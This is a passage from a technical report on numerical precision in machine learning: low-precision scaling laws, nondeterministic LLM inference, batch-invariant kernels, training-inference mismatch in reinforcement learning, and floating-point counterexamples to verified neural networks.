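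Kumar and colleagues suggest that longer training packs more information into each weight, so the same rounding error does more damage, but they call their explanations speculative. Training in low precision reduces the problem because the weights adapt to rounding. A single formula covering rounding during and after training explained 90% of the variation across more than 1,000 combinations of training and final precision.

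### Counting exponent and fraction bits separately

A 4-bit integer and a 4-bit floating-point number have the same P but represent different values. According to *Scaling Laws for Floating-Point Quantization Training* (2025), the effective-parameter formula fits the shortest floating-point formats poorly, such as one with a single exponent bit and a single fraction bit. The paper keeps the Chinchilla formula and adds a penalty:

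penalty = (D^β / N^α) · log₂(B) / (γ · (e + 0.5)^3.2 · (m + 0.5)^3.0)

Here e and m are the numbers of exponent and fraction bits, and B is now the number of values that share a scale. An exponent bit counts slightly more than a fraction bit. The best split is two exponent bits and one fraction bit for a 4-bit number (the layout of NVFP4's elements), four and three for 8 bits (E4M3), and eight and seven for 16 bits (BF16).

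The penalty grows with D, so too much data can raise the loss even during training. For a model with a billion weights, the formula predicts that this happens beyond 0.4 trillion tokens in 4 bits, 27 trillion in E4M3 and 1,730 trillion in BF16.

The paper also derives a critical precision, the number of bits that gives the lowest loss for a fixed amount of compute and data. It grows roughly as D^0.084, where D is the amount of data, so ten times more data raises it by about 21%. When each group of 128 numbers shares one scale, the published constants give 5.2 bits for a trillion tokens and 6.3 for 10 trillion. The critical precision stays between 4 and 8 bits for datasets of 0.1 to 100 trillion tokens.

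The researchers trained 366 models, mostly with 41 to 679 million weights and on 10 to 100 billion tokens. They report accurate predictions for models with 1.2, 7 and 70 billion weights. However, they rounded only the weights and the layer inputs used to compute the weight gradient, and kept the gradients and the layer inputs used in the forward pass in higher precision.

NVIDIA's 4-bit run from the previous section is a harder test of the formula because it used a hundred times more data than the largest runs in the fit. For 12 billion weights, 10 trillion tokens and 16 numbers per scale, the formula gives a loss about 5.5% above BF16. NVIDIA measured a loss slightly more than 1.5% above FP8, even though its recipe rounded more of the arithmetic. The recipe kept about 16% of the linear layers in BF16, but that is unlikely to explain such a large difference. Its Hadamard transforms and stochastic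 rounding are more likely reasons, because the formula has no term for the rounding method.

### A scaling law with a proof

Kumar and colleagues chose their formula because it fitted well, and the floating-point penalty is justified in the same way. Theorists have since derived such laws for simple models. *Scaling Laws for Precision in High-Dimensional Linear Regression* (2026) gave lower bounds on the error that low-precision training leaves. Wang and Michael Mahoney proved upper and lower bounds, matching up to constant factors, for a two-layer linear network trained with stochastic rounding.

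The first layer of this network is random and fixed, and turns each input into M numbers called features. Training adjusts only the second layer, using new random data at every step. Each step uses the features twice, once in the forward pass to make a prediction and once in the backward pass to compute the gradient. Wang and Mahoney round these two copies independently and keep everything else exact, including the weights.

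They worked out how fast the error can fall as the compute budget F grows, given a fixed number of bits, a constant learning rate, and the best choice of width M and training time. The result depends on how fast the variance of successive input directions in the data falls (a) and how fast their contribution to the correct answer falls (b). The table applies to the average of the weights over all steps. The last two columns use a = 2 and b = 1.5, the values in their simulations.

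| Rounded features | Error falls like | With a = 2, b = 1.5 | Compute needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | F^(−(b−1)/(a+1)) | F^(−1/6) | 64 times |
| Forward only | F^(−(b−1)/(a+1)) | F^(−1/6) | 64 times |
| Backward only | F^(−(b−1)/(a+b)) | F^(−1/7) | 128 times |
| Both | F^(−(b−1)/(2a)) | F^(−1/8) | 256 times |

Forward rounding changes only the constant in front of the power, because its error shrinks with network width at the same rate as the error the network would have anyway. Backward rounding adds an error that stops shrinking if a wider network also trains for as long as exact arithmetic would allow. The best choice is then a wider network with less training. The error falls more slowly but still goes to zero, whereas Li and colleagues proved that rounding the weights leaves an error floor.

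Averaging the weights changes which pass needs more bits. Forward rounding increases the loss more than backward rounding for the final weights of a wide network, but backward rounding increases it more for averaged weights. When five fraction bits were divided between the passes in simulations, the best split was four forward and one backward for the final weights, and two forward and three backward for the averaged weights.

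The best time to use high precision depends on whether the final weights or the averaged weights are used. Later training steps partly repair an early error, so the final weights benefit most from extra bits late in training. An early backward error affects every later set of weights in the average, so the averaged weights benefit more from extra backward bits early in training.

Stochastic rounding cannot lower the expected error of the averaged weights at the same width and training time. It can lower the error at a fixed compute budget, because each step takes less compute, which leaves room for a wider network or more training. With one fraction bit in both passes, the best simulated network had 9.7% lower error than the best one with exact arithmetic. The compute estimate only counts bits, so the saving on a real chip could be smaller.

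Some of the theory only partly matched the experiments. When both passes were rounded, the simulated error followed F^(−1/6) more closely than the predicted F^(−1/8), though the simulations did not meet all the theorem's conditions. A learning-rate schedule derived for backward rounding did slightly worse than the one for exact arithmetic. In a small transformer with one-bit rounding, using the same rounded numbers in both passes gave a lower loss than rounding them independently for each pass, which the theorem assumes.

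### Tests on 4-bit block-scaled formats

Rounding in the backward pass does not change what a network can represent, but it makes each gradient less informative. Castro, Panferov and colleagues (2025), in *Quartet*, therefore used two multipliers, one for the effective number of weights and one for the effective number of tokens:

L = (A · (r_N · N)^(−α) + B · (r_D · D)^(−β))^γ + E

Their own MXFP4 method had r_N = 0.64 and r_D = 0.94, so 100 million 4-bit weights were as effective as 64 million full-precision weights, and 100 billion tokens were as effective as 94 billion in full-precision training. These values depend on more than the number of bits. With MXFP4 in the forward pass, r_N was 0.44 with stochastic rounding, 0.61 with round-to-nearest and 0.65 with a method that also adjusts the scales to reduce the error.

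*Mixed Precision Scaling Laws for Quantized Pretraining* (Kim, Saha and colleagues, 2026) reports results for 375 models, trained with every combination of BF16, MXFP8 and NVFP4 for the forward and backward passes. One model had 430 million weights and was trained on 12.8 billion tokens, like the worked example above. With NVFP4 in the forward pass only, its loss was 0.94% higher than with BF16. The formula of Kumar and colleagues predicts 9%, or about 7.5% if the attention cache is left unrounded. The constants in that formula come from integer formats with one scale for a whole tensor of layer inputs, while NVFP4 has a scale for every 16 numbers. Kumar and colleagues warn that the constants depend on the setup and that the form of the law matters more. Others have reused that form with newer methods, and *1-Bit Wonder* (2026), for example, applies it to weights quantized by k-means clustering.

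Kim and colleagues also argue that the form is incomplete. In both the Kumar and the Castro formulas, the extra loss from rounding disappears when the model is large enough and has enough data. But a weight that keeps switching between two rounded values, like the one in the earlier example, causes extra loss however long training runs. They therefore add two constants to Castro's formula, one for each pass, that do not shrink as N or D grows.

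They fitted both formulas to smaller models or shorter runs and predicted the loss for the rest. The table gives the average prediction error as a percentage of the loss.

| Predicted runs | Castro's formula | With the constant errors |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-type, larger model | 0.39% | 0.10% |
| Llama-type, more tokens | 0.23% | 0.22% |
| Qwen3, larger model | 0.08% | 0.06% |
| Qwen3, more tokens | 0.12% | 0.06% |

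The new formula had a lower mean squared error in all four tests, by a factor of 1.6 to 11. Most of the improvement comes from the forward constant. Removing it triples the typical squared error, while removing the backward constant raises it by only 9%, so the evidence for a lasting backward error is weak. The predictions are accurate enough to estimate a 4-bit loss gap of about 1%, but not to distinguish recipes that differ by less than 0.1%.

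Wang and Mahoney's law has no such lasting error because their weights stay exact and their rounding is unbiased. Kim and colleagues round the weights to the nearest value, which can cause the switching.

Kim and colleagues find that the best precision rises with the compute budget, because the constant errors make up a growing share of the loss as the other terms shrink. Kumar and colleagues had concluded that it does not depend on the budget. If NVFP4 runs three times as fast as BF16 and MXFP8 1.8 times as fast, MXFP8 is the best choice by Kim and colleagues' formula in the forward pass from about 10^20 operations and in both passes from about 5 × 10^22. NVIDIA's 10-trillion-token run took about 7 × 10^23 operations by the usual count, so by this formula 8 bits would have been the best choice in both passes. This is a long extrapolation, because the largest run in the fit took only about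 2 × 10^20 operations.

According to the same formula, the backward pass should move to 4 bits first, since it does two thirds of the computation and loses less accuracy. Thinking Machines Lab did the opposite with Inkling 2 Small. The formula covers only the computation in pretraining, while the lab also wanted fast text generation, which uses only the forward pass.

Kim and colleagues extended the formula to models that mix MXFP8 and NVFP4 layers. With half of the layers in each format, keeping the first and last layers in MXFP8 during the backward pass left 33% of the loss gap, while keeping the middle layers in MXFP8 left 71%. In the forward pass, the choice made little difference (47% and 50%).

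### What a smooth formula cannot foresee

These formulas describe runs that finish normally. Kumar and colleagues found that training often diverged with 3-bit layer inputs or a 3-bit attention cache, and left those runs out of the fit. With their published constants, the factor for layer inputs is slightly negative at 3 bits, so the formula can't predict a loss there. At 4 bits it predicts an ordinary-looking loss, even for a run that is about to fail.

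Castro and colleagues compared their method with four earlier ones, including LSS, on a model with 30 million weights. With 50 tokens per weight, LSS reached a loss of 3.398, close to their method's 3.382. With 25, 100, 200 and 400 tokens per weight, LSS training ended in "not a number" values, which appeared at arbitrary points without warning earlier in training. Testing LSS only at 50 tokens per weight would not have revealed the problem. Castro and colleagues could not fit multipliers to LSS or to HALO, another unstable method.

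*Characterization and Mitigation of Training Instabilities in Microscaling Formats* (2025) fitted the Chinchilla formula to runs that quantized only the forward pass to limit instability. Such a fit can show how much a stable recipe raises the loss, but not whether the same recipe stays stable in a larger model. The 8-billion-weight model that diverged after 300 billion tokens of fully 4-bit training was almost nine times larger than the largest model in Kim and colleagues' fit, and had trained on more than eight times as much data.

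A formula can also miss a change in ranking between two stable methods. Castro and colleagues found that round-to-nearest in the backward pass can be better than stochastic rounding in short runs, but stochastic rounding is better above about 400 tokens per weight. A formula that gives each method one fixed r_D cannot predict this reversal, because if the forward pass is the same, the method with the higher r_D has the lower predicted loss at every run length.

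## Generating text and reinforcement learning when two programs round differently

The scaling laws in the previous section predict the average loss over many tokens, but a user reads one answer at a time. The same model can give different answers to the same prompt even when the program makes no random choices. Reinforcement learning has a related problem because one program generates the model's answers and another, which rounds differently, computes gradients from them.

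### How other users' requests change an answer

In exact arithmetic, greedy decoding would always give the same answer to a prompt. Thinking Machines Lab tested this in *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) by sending the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" 1,000 times to a Qwen3 model with 235 billion weights. The model gave 80 different answers, and the most common one appeared 78 times. All 1,000 answers began with the same 102 tokens, up to Feynman's birthplace, where 992 continued with "Queens, New York" and eight with "New York City".

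Some GPU routines add numbers in an unpredictable order because their parallel threads finish in an unpredictable order. This is a popular explanation for differing results, but a language model doesn't need those routines for its forward pass. When the lab multiplied the same two matrices 1,000 times, every result had the same bits.

The order of additions changes because servers process requests from many users together, as a batch, and the batch size varies with the number of people using the service. A GPU routine, called a kernel, divides up its sums according to the batch size. A large batch has enough sums for every core of the GPU to work on its own. In a small batch, some cores would have nothing to do, so the kernel splits each sum among several cores and then adds their partial totals. This adds the same numbers in a different order, so the rounding differs.

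In one test, the lab multiplied a single row of numbers by a matrix, then repeated the calculation with that row as the first of 2,048 rows. The results for the row differed by up to 1,669. The terms in each sum add up to about two billion in absolute value, so the difference is less than one part in a million. The server still gives the same results whenever it receives the same set of requests, but users don't know or control what other users send.

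Such a small difference changes the text only if two tokens are almost tied. The example from Yuan and colleagues earlier in the report, where one run chose "know" and another chose "have", shows how coarse the scores can be. Softmax makes the ratio of two probabilities equal to e raised to the difference between their scores. In the first run the probabilities were 49.75% and 43.91%, and

49.75 / 43.91 = 1.133 = e^0.125

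BF16 numbers between 16 and 32 are 0.125 apart. The gaps between the other leading candidates are also close to multiples of 0.125, so the program probably rounded the scores to BF16 before the softmax. If so, the scores for "know" and "have" were 0.125 apart in the first run and equal in the second. When a score lies near the midpoint between two BF16 numbers, a tiny change can make it round the other way, which can turn a 13% lead into a tie.

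In *LLM-42*, Gond, Kamath and colleagues (2026) measured how quickly two texts diverge after the first different token. They sent 350 requests to Llama-3.1-8B one at a time, then sent the same requests at six per second so that the server would batch them. Each answer was 512 tokens long. Typically, the first few hundred tokens matched, and some answers matched completely. But after the first mismatch, most answers had almost no matching tokens before the second. The comparison is position by position, so one extra word makes the rest of a sentence count as different even if the wording is the same. The results therefore don't show that the answers differed in meaning.

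Longer answers are more likely to change because they contain more near-ties. If every token had an independent 0.01% chance of changing, about 5% of 500-token answers would change somewhere, compared with about 63% of 10,000-token answers.

### How often answers change in each format

Yuan and colleagues measured this with greedy decoding on four models with 7 or 8 billion weights. Two were reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before they answer. Each model answered the same questions under 12 configurations, covering two types of GPU, two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32 questions.

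On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, more than 90% of the answers from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B differed between configurations in BF16, compared with 2.2% in FP32. The differences also tended to start later in FP32, so they had less effect on the final answer.

The table compares this reasoning model with an ordinary chat model on the same problems. It gives the standard deviation across the 12 configurations, so 0 means the configuration made no difference.

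| Model | Measure | BF16 | FP16 | FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Accuracy, percentage points | 1.04 | 1.12 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B | Answer length, tokens | 2,774 | 2,090 | 139 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Accuracy, percentage points | 0.83 | 0.36 | 0.00 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | Answer length, tokens | 53 | 15 | 0 |

FP16 rounds eight times more finely than BF16, but it helped the reasoning model much less than the chat model. The reasoning model's accuracy varied most on the AIME 2024 competition problems, with a standard deviation of 9.15 points in BF16, 5.74 in FP16 and 0 in FP32. That test has only 30 problems, so 9.15 points is less than three problems. Even so, a researcher who runs it once in BF16 could easily mistake the effect of a change of GPU for an improvement in the model.

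Averaging over many randomly sampled answers reduces the variation in scores between configurations. With 16 attempts per AIME problem, the standard deviation of the reasoning model's average score across six configurations was 1.72 points in BF16 and 1.18 in FP32. With 64 attempts, it was 0.37 in BF16 and 0.74 in FP32, so neither format consistently gave more stable scores.

FP32 takes twice as much memory and time as BF16. Yuan and colleagues therefore propose LayerCast, which stores the weights in BF16 and converts each layer's weights to FP32 just before using them. It needs 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of answers differed between configurations. Higher precision makes near-ties rarer but doesn't eliminate them, so neither FP32 nor LayerCast guarantees identical answers.

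### Reused prompts and 4-bit agents

An answer can also change when a server handles only one request at a time. Many requests start with text that the server has already processed, such as the earlier part of a conversation. Most servers keep the intermediate results for that text and reuse them, which is called prefix caching. This saves a lot of computation but changes how many tokens the server processes at once.

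Suppose an attention kernel sums in blocks of 32 tokens. A request with 128 tokens fills four blocks. If the server has already cached 80 of them, some kernels handle the 80 cached and 48 new tokens separately, which takes three blocks plus two. The sums now have five parts instead of four, so they round differently.

*Same Request, Different Answer* (2026) isolates this effect with 80 tasks in which a model calls software tools over several turns. Tasks averaged about ten requests, and every request contained the whole conversation so far. The server ran one request at a time with greedy decoding. Without prefix caching, repeated runs gave the same tokens and probabilities in all ten configurations.

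With prefix caching, Qwen2.5-7B diverged from its uncached run in 37.4% of tasks with 16-bit weights and 82.5% with 4-bit weights. These figures come from ten separate server histories on llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on personal computers. A different token in a tool call can change what the tool returns and everything after it.

With 4-bit weights, near-ties became only about 1.2 times as common. The main change was that caching disturbed the gap between the top two tokens 4.9 times as much with 3-bit weights as with 16-bit weights. When the server ran the 4-bit weights through its 16-bit kernels, divergence was about as common as with 16-bit weights. Most of the extra divergence therefore came from the kernels for quantized weights rather than from the rounded weights themselves.

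The server also had a second cache, which stored whole conversations and was on by default. It made two runs of the same workload differ, because its contents depended on earlier requests. When the experimenters restored the cache to the same state before each run, the results were identical again.

Caching changed some answers to school mathematics problems from right to wrong and others from wrong to right, with no detectable change in average accuracy.

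### Kernels that ignore the batch size

A server can give the same answer every time by using kernels that add numbers in the same order whatever the batch size. Thinking Machines wrote such batch-invariant kernels for matrix multiplication, attention and normalization, the three operations in a forward pass that add up long lists of numbers.

Attention was the hardest, because the list of earlier tokens can be very long and the GPU must split it among its cores to process it quickly. Standard kernels set the number of pieces and divide the list evenly, so 1,000 tokens might become four pieces of 250. The batch-invariant kernel fixes the size of the pieces instead, so with pieces of 256, 1,000 tokens always become three full pieces and one of 232, however many requests the server is handling. The kernel also puts cached and new tokens into one list before it starts, which removes the problem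 with prefix caching.

With these kernels, all 1,000 answers about Feynman were identical, but generating them was slower. A server with one GPU took 26 seconds to answer 1,000 short requests with the standard kernels and 55 seconds with the first batch-invariant version. A better attention kernel cut this to 42 seconds, still about 60% longer than with the standard kernels.

Estimates of the slowdown vary with the hardware and software. Thinking Machines measured a loss of about 20% in matrix multiplication speed, but when Gond and colleagues tested the same kernels on their own GPUs, peak speed fell by 63%. They attribute this to hardware features that only the standard kernels use. On complete workloads, the server program SGLang processed 24 to 36% fewer tokens per second in its batch-invariant mode.

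The kernels fix the order of additions only for one version of the software on one type of GPU, so a different chip can still give a different answer.

### Checking tokens and redoing the wrong ones

A batch-invariant server slows down every request in a batch, even if only one user needs a reproducible answer. LLM-42 avoids this by generating tokens with the fast kernels and checking them afterwards.

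The check relies on a property of most GPU kernels. They add in a different order when the batch size changes, but in the same order whenever the input has the same shape. LLM-42 therefore runs the check on a fixed number of tokens every time. Suppose this number is four, and the server has already confirmed the token A. The procedure is:

1. The fast kernels generate three more tokens, B, C and D.
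2. The server feeds A, B, C and D through the model again in one pass of fixed shape. For each of the four, this pass gives the token that should come next.
3. If the pass gives B, C and D again, the server accepts them, together with the new token that follows D.
4. If it gives B and then X instead of C, the server keeps B, replaces C with X, throws D away and continues from X.

Either way, the server replaces the cached results for the accepted tokens with those from the checking pass. Otherwise, small differences from the fast kernels would remain in the cache and could change a later token. The server shows tokens to the user only after checking them.

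Checking more tokens at a time uses the GPU more efficiently, but the server has to recompute more of them, because one wrong token makes it discard the rest of the group. In a test with Llama-3.1-8B, the server recomputed 6.8% of the tokens when it checked 32 at a time and 46% when it checked 256. Checking took 0.75 milliseconds per token for small groups and 0.05 milliseconds for groups of 512. Gond and colleagues get most of both benefits by checking short groups from several requests in the same pass, for example 32 tokens from each of eight requests.

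They compared speeds with 11 simultaneous requests, only one of which needed a reproducible answer:

| Server | Tokens per second |
|---|---|
| Standard kernels, no guarantee | 931 |
| Batch-invariant kernels for the whole batch | 415 |
| LLM-42, checking one request | 911 |

The advantage shrinks as more users ask for reproducible answers. Even when every request needed a reproducible answer, LLM-42 was faster than SGLang's batch-invariant mode in seven of eight workloads and 6% slower in the other. The server had to recompute at most 11% of the tokens. The evaluation covers one model with 8 billion weights. A reasoning model with many near-ties might need more recomputation.

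### When the most probable token disappeared

Most of the differences so far come from correct programs that round differently. In 2025, mixed precision combined with an approximate operation made some of Anthropic's Claude models give worse answers. The company explained the cause in *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025).

Claude usually picks each token at random from the most probable ones. It runs on several kinds of hardware, including Google's TPU chips. In December 2024, Anthropic found that its TPU program occasionally dropped the most probable token at settings where it should always have chosen that token, and deployed a workaround.

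The cause was a mismatch in precision. The models computed token probabilities in BF16, but the TPU compiler converted some later operations to FP32 because they run faster in FP32. Operations could then disagree on which token was most probable. As a simplified example, suppose one operation finds that the largest probability is 0.4010 in FP32, and another keeps only tokens with at least that probability. If the second operation reads the BF16 copy, where the same token has a probability of 0.4004, it drops that token.

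In late August 2025, Anthropic deployed new sampling code that fixed this mismatch and removed the workaround. The workaround had also been hiding a separate bug in the approximate top-k operation. Approximate top-k should make mistakes only among the least probable tokens it returns, where they hardly matter. But at some batch sizes and in some model configurations, this operation could get the result entirely wrong and drop the most probable token. The bug appeared or disappeared depending on which operations ran before or after it and whether engineers had turned on debugging tools.

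Anthropic confirmed that the bug affected Claude Haiku 3.5 and believes it may also have affected some requests to Sonnet 4 and Opus 3. It withdrew the new code from Haiku 3.5 on September 4 and from Opus 3 on September 12. It also withdrew the code from Sonnet 4, although it could not reproduce the bug there.

The company's tests missed the problem for several reasons. Claude often recovers from a single bad token, so the benchmark scores, which were already noisy, hardly moved. Privacy rules limited which conversations engineers could read. Two unrelated bugs were also degrading answers. One sent some requests to the wrong servers, and the other occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers. Users therefore reported different symptoms on different platforms, which looked like random variation.

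Anthropic switched to an exact top-k and moved some surrounding operations to FP32. The exact version had once been too slow, but the engineers found that it now reduced speed only slightly. They also developed tests that distinguish a working program from a broken one more reliably, and planned to run quality tests continuously on the servers that customers use.

The rounding differences in Yuan and colleagues' tests had no consistent effect on average accuracy. This bug did harm because it removed the best token altogether, whereas a small change in probability can displace the best token only if another is almost as probable.

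### Why reinforcement learning is exposed

Reinforcement learning makes a model's higher-scoring answers more probable. Developers usually use two programs for this. An inference program such as vLLM writes the answers because it generates text quickly. A training program then recomputes the probability of every token in those answers and calculates the gradients. Both load the same weights, but they use different kernels and process different numbers of tokens at once, so their probabilities differ slightly.

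The inference program gives an answer y probability μ(y), and the training program gives it probability π(y). The standard gradient is an average over answers drawn from π, but the answers come from μ, so the average is biased. For example, if there are only two possible answers and the training program gives each a probability of 50%, but the inference program writes the first 60% of the time, the first answer has too much influence on the gradient.

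Importance weighting corrects this by multiplying each answer's contribution by π(y)/μ(y). Here the weights are 0.5/0.6 ≈ 0.83 and 0.5/0.4 = 1.25. The first answer then counts for 0.6 × 0.83 ≈ 0.5 and the second for 0.4 × 1.25 = 0.5, which match their probabilities under π.

For real answers, the ratio can be far from 1, because an answer's probability is the product of its tokens' probabilities. The logarithms of the token ratios add up, as errors do in the λ = 1 case of the error recursion. *Where Rounding Happens Matters* (Ke, Cai and Wang, 2026) measured this for a reasoning model with 1.5 billion weights in BF16. On average, a token's log-probability was 0.00065 higher in the inference program than in the training program. The average answer had about 5,600 tokens, so the difference over a whole answer was 3.65. The inference program therefore typically gave its own answers e^3.65 ≈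 38 times the probability that the training program did. For a model with 8 billion weights, whose answers averaged about 1,070 tokens, the factor was only 1.5.

The differences add up even when the rounding errors themselves have no bias. Suppose the inference program gives two tokens probabilities of 52% and 48%, and the training program gives them 48% and 52%. Neither program is biased towards high or low values. But the inference program picks the first token slightly more often, and that is the token it rates higher than the training program does. The average log difference is

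0.52 × ln(0.52/0.48) + 0.48 × ln(0.48/0.52) = 0.0032

which is positive, and it is positive whenever the two sets of probabilities differ at all. This average is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the usual measure of the mismatch.

Thinking Machines compared three ways of training a model on mathematics problems. Without a correction, the reward collapsed partway through training, around the time the KL divergence spiked. With importance weighting, training was smooth and the divergence stayed around 0.001, with occasional spikes. In the third run, the inference and training programs gave bitwise identical results, so the divergence was exactly zero, and training was smooth without any correction.

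### More precision for both programs

Importance weighting can slow learning, because the ratios for long answers vary so much that a few answers can dominate the gradient. Common implementations also need an extra forward pass, which increases the compute needed for training by about 25%, according to Qi and colleagues. The mismatch remains after training, because the weights were tuned for the training program's probabilities, but users get answers from the inference program.

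Qi and colleagues proposed using FP16 instead of BF16 in both programs. This made the mismatch between the programs about 24 times smaller when measured over whole answers.

The test of the effect on training used 1,460 mathematics problems that the starting model, with 1.5 billion weights, solved in 20 to 80% of its attempts. A model trained with a sound method should eventually solve nearly all of them. The ranges in the table come from two training frameworks.

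| Correction for the mismatch | Format | Highest training accuracy | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | BF16 | 73–84% | Collapsed |
| Separate weight for each token | BF16 | 82–88% | Collapsed |
| One weight per answer, extreme answers dropped | BF16 | 95% | Stable but slow |
| One weight per answer | FP16 | 99% | Stable |

In FP16, the choice of algorithm hardly mattered. Its higher precision also helped in models with 14 and 30 billion weights. Training in BF16 and running inference in FP32 also prevented the collapse but made inference nearly three times slower.

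FP16's main drawback is its narrow range. Qi and colleagues note that values in very large models might exceed its maximum, and training also needs loss scaling.

A smaller mismatch does not always give a better model. In *Relax*, Zhang, Ning and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion weights, in both BF16 and FP16. The absolute difference between the two programs' log-probabilities was 0.0122 in BF16 and 0.0016 in FP16, a ratio close to the factor of eight between the formats' spacings. The FP16 run learned faster at first, reaching a positive reward after about 15 steps instead of 30. But the BF16 run did not collapse, and the final rewards differed by less than 0.03.

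*Rethinking Training-Inference Mismatch in LLM Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes an additional problem with mixture-of-experts models. These models choose each token's experts by score, so a tiny difference can send a token through different experts in the two programs. One remedy is to record which experts the inference program chose and make the training program use the same ones. In tests by Zhang and colleagues on a 30-billion-weight model, this cut the mismatch by about 38%. It made each step 1.9% longer in their own system and 32% longer in another framework. Here too, the rewards were about the same with and without the remedy.

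### Aligning where the programs round

The two programs can also differ in when they round, even if both use BF16. Suppose a layer computes 1.5 × 1.0078125 and then subtracts 1.5. The exact product is 1.51171875, which BF16 cannot represent. A program that keeps the product in FP32 and rounds to BF16 only after the subtraction gets 0.01171875, which is exact. A program that rounds the product to BF16 before subtracting uses 1.515625 instead and gets 0.015625, which is a third too large.

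This happens in practice because compilers speed up programs by fusing small operations into one kernel, which keeps the intermediate values in FP32. Without compilation, each operation rounds its result to BF16. Ke and colleagues trained the 1.5-billion-weight model with and without compilation in each program. Training was stable when both programs were compiled or neither was, and it collapsed whenever only one was. Agreement between the programs therefore mattered more than precision. When the training program was not compiled, switching off compilation in the inference program restored stability even though it made the arithmetic less precise.

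Ke and colleagues then looked for the places where compilation moves the rounding in models of the Qwen family. They found three:

- the rotation that encodes each token's position in the attention calculation, known as RoPE
- the multiplication inside the feed-forward layers
- the addition and normalization between layers

They changed the training program to keep FP32 values in these places, as the compiled inference program does, and left the large matrix multiplications unchanged.

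The experiments used four models with 1.5 to 8 billion weights. With the default BF16 programs, every model improved at first and then lost accuracy. Aligning all three places prevented the collapse in every model, and so did aligning the RoPE calculation alone. Aligning RoPE alone slowed the forward and backward passes by 0.9 to 2.0%, compared with 5.3 to 10.9% for aligning all three places.

These changes removed only a small part of the mismatch. Before training, aligning RoPE reduced the KL divergence by 22% in one model, 9% in another and 3% in a third. Using FP32 only for the multiplication in the feed-forward layers increased the divergence by 2% in one model and 11% in another, despite the extra precision. Ke and colleagues suggest that errors in some places disturb training much more than errors in others, so the average mismatch is a poor guide to stability. They did not test this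 explanation directly.

They also checked whether the values at these places are spread evenly between neighbouring BF16 numbers, which is necessary for round-to-nearest errors to cancel reliably. These values were spread much less evenly than the outputs of matrix multiplications. But the additions between layers had the least even values, while the RoPE calculation accounted for most of the reduction in mismatch, so unevenness alone does not explain the result.

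All four models belong to the same family, and both datasets consist of mathematics problems. The collapse also depends on the setup. The BF16 run in *Relax* used a 4-billion-weight Qwen3 model, as one of Ke and colleagues' runs did, but with different training and inference programs, and it stayed stable. No one has yet found a measurement at the start of training that reliably predicts which runs will collapse. In the runs of Qi and colleagues, however, the mismatch grew before every collapse and stayed bounded in the stable runs, so developers who track it during training may be able to stop or change a run before the reward falls.

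## Proving that a rounded network meets a specification

Tracking the mismatch between two programs during a run covers only the inputs in that run. A proof can give a stronger guarantee by covering every input in a stated region, but that guarantee is worth little if the proof is based on different arithmetic from the device's.

### Three versions of the same network

A formal specification consists of a condition on the inputs and a condition on the outputs. A network f meets it if, for every x,

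x satisfies the input condition ⟹ f(x) satisfies the output condition

The most common example is robustness. The input condition is that an image differs from a given photo by at most ε, and the output condition is that the network assigns it the same class as the photo. Any image that satisfies the first condition but not the second is a counterexample and refutes the claim.

The f in this formula can stand for three different things:

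- the network over the real numbers, which never rounds
- the floating-point program, which rounds after each operation and adds in a particular order
- the integer version, in which weights and layer inputs are whole numbers with fixed scale factors

Henzinger, Lechner and Žikelić (2020), in *Scalable Verification of Quantized Neural Networks (Technical Report)*, call these "interpretations" of a network and point out that a property of one need not hold for another. Most verification tools analyse the real-number network because it is easiest to reason about, but devices run one of the other two.

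Sena, Song and colleagues (2021), in *Verifying Quantized Neural Networks using SMT-Based Model Checking*, illustrate the difference with a network that has two inputs:

f(x₁, x₂) = ReLU(2x₁ − 3x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + 4x₂)

The output must be at least 2.7 for the input (0.749, 0.498). In exact arithmetic, the output is 0.004 + 2.741 = 2.745, so the network passes. Sena and colleagues report an output of 2.6867 in a format with six fraction bits, which can represent only multiples of 1/64, so the network fails.

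The rounding rule matters here as much as the number of bits. If the program cuts off the extra digits, it stores the inputs as 47/64 and 31/64, and the output is 2.6875. The published figure is different, but it is not a multiple of 1/64, so it is probably an error. If the program rounds to nearest, it stores 0.75 and 0.5, and the output is 2.75, which meets the specification.

### Counterexamples to verified networks

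FP32 rounds far more finely than this, so a proof over the real numbers might seem safe for an FP32 program. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, showed that it is not. They trained small image classifiers on handwritten digits (MNIST) and on CIFAR-10, and checked their robustness with MIPVerify, a verifier that ignores the rounding in the network. They then looked for counterexamples in three steps:

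1. They darkened a certified image until the verifier only just certified it. Reducing the brightness factor by another 10^-7 or so would have made it fail.
2. They used the verifier to find the image in the permitted region where the correct class had the smallest lead over the others.
3. They changed the pixels of that image at random by up to 2 × 10^-7 at a time, stayed inside the region, and kept each change that reduced the lead.

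They tried 32 images from each dataset on five PyTorch implementations of convolution, the main operation in these networks. In 82 of the 320 cases, they found an image that the network misclassified although the verifier had ruled this out. All five implementations failed at least once on each dataset. Winograd convolution, which is faster but rounds more, failed most often, in 32 of 64 cases.

The starting image determined the outcome in most of these cases. The search succeeded in all 35 cases where the remaining lead was below 8.3 × 10^-7. In 18 of those, rounding had changed the class before the search began. These near-ties resemble the ones that change a language model's next token, but Jia and Rinard produced them deliberately.

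Proofs for ordinary images are less fragile. *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution* (Murray, 2026) tested a certifier that leaves more room for error than MIPVerify and computes in exact arithmetic. For three normally trained FP32 networks, Murray found counterexamples only for regions with a radius between about 4 × 10^-8 and 2 × 10^-6. At the standard radii of 0.141 to 0.3, a search through images with ordinary 8-bit pixels found none, though it could have missed some.

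That changes if an attacker can choose the weights. Murray added 1,000,000 to every neuron in the last hidden layer of the MNIST network and made the output layer subtract the effect. In exact arithmetic this changes almost nothing. But FP32 numbers near 1,000,000 are 0.0625 apart, so each neuron's value loses its fine detail. The output layer then adds many large numbers and rounds those sums too. Subtracting the offset doesn't remove these errors.

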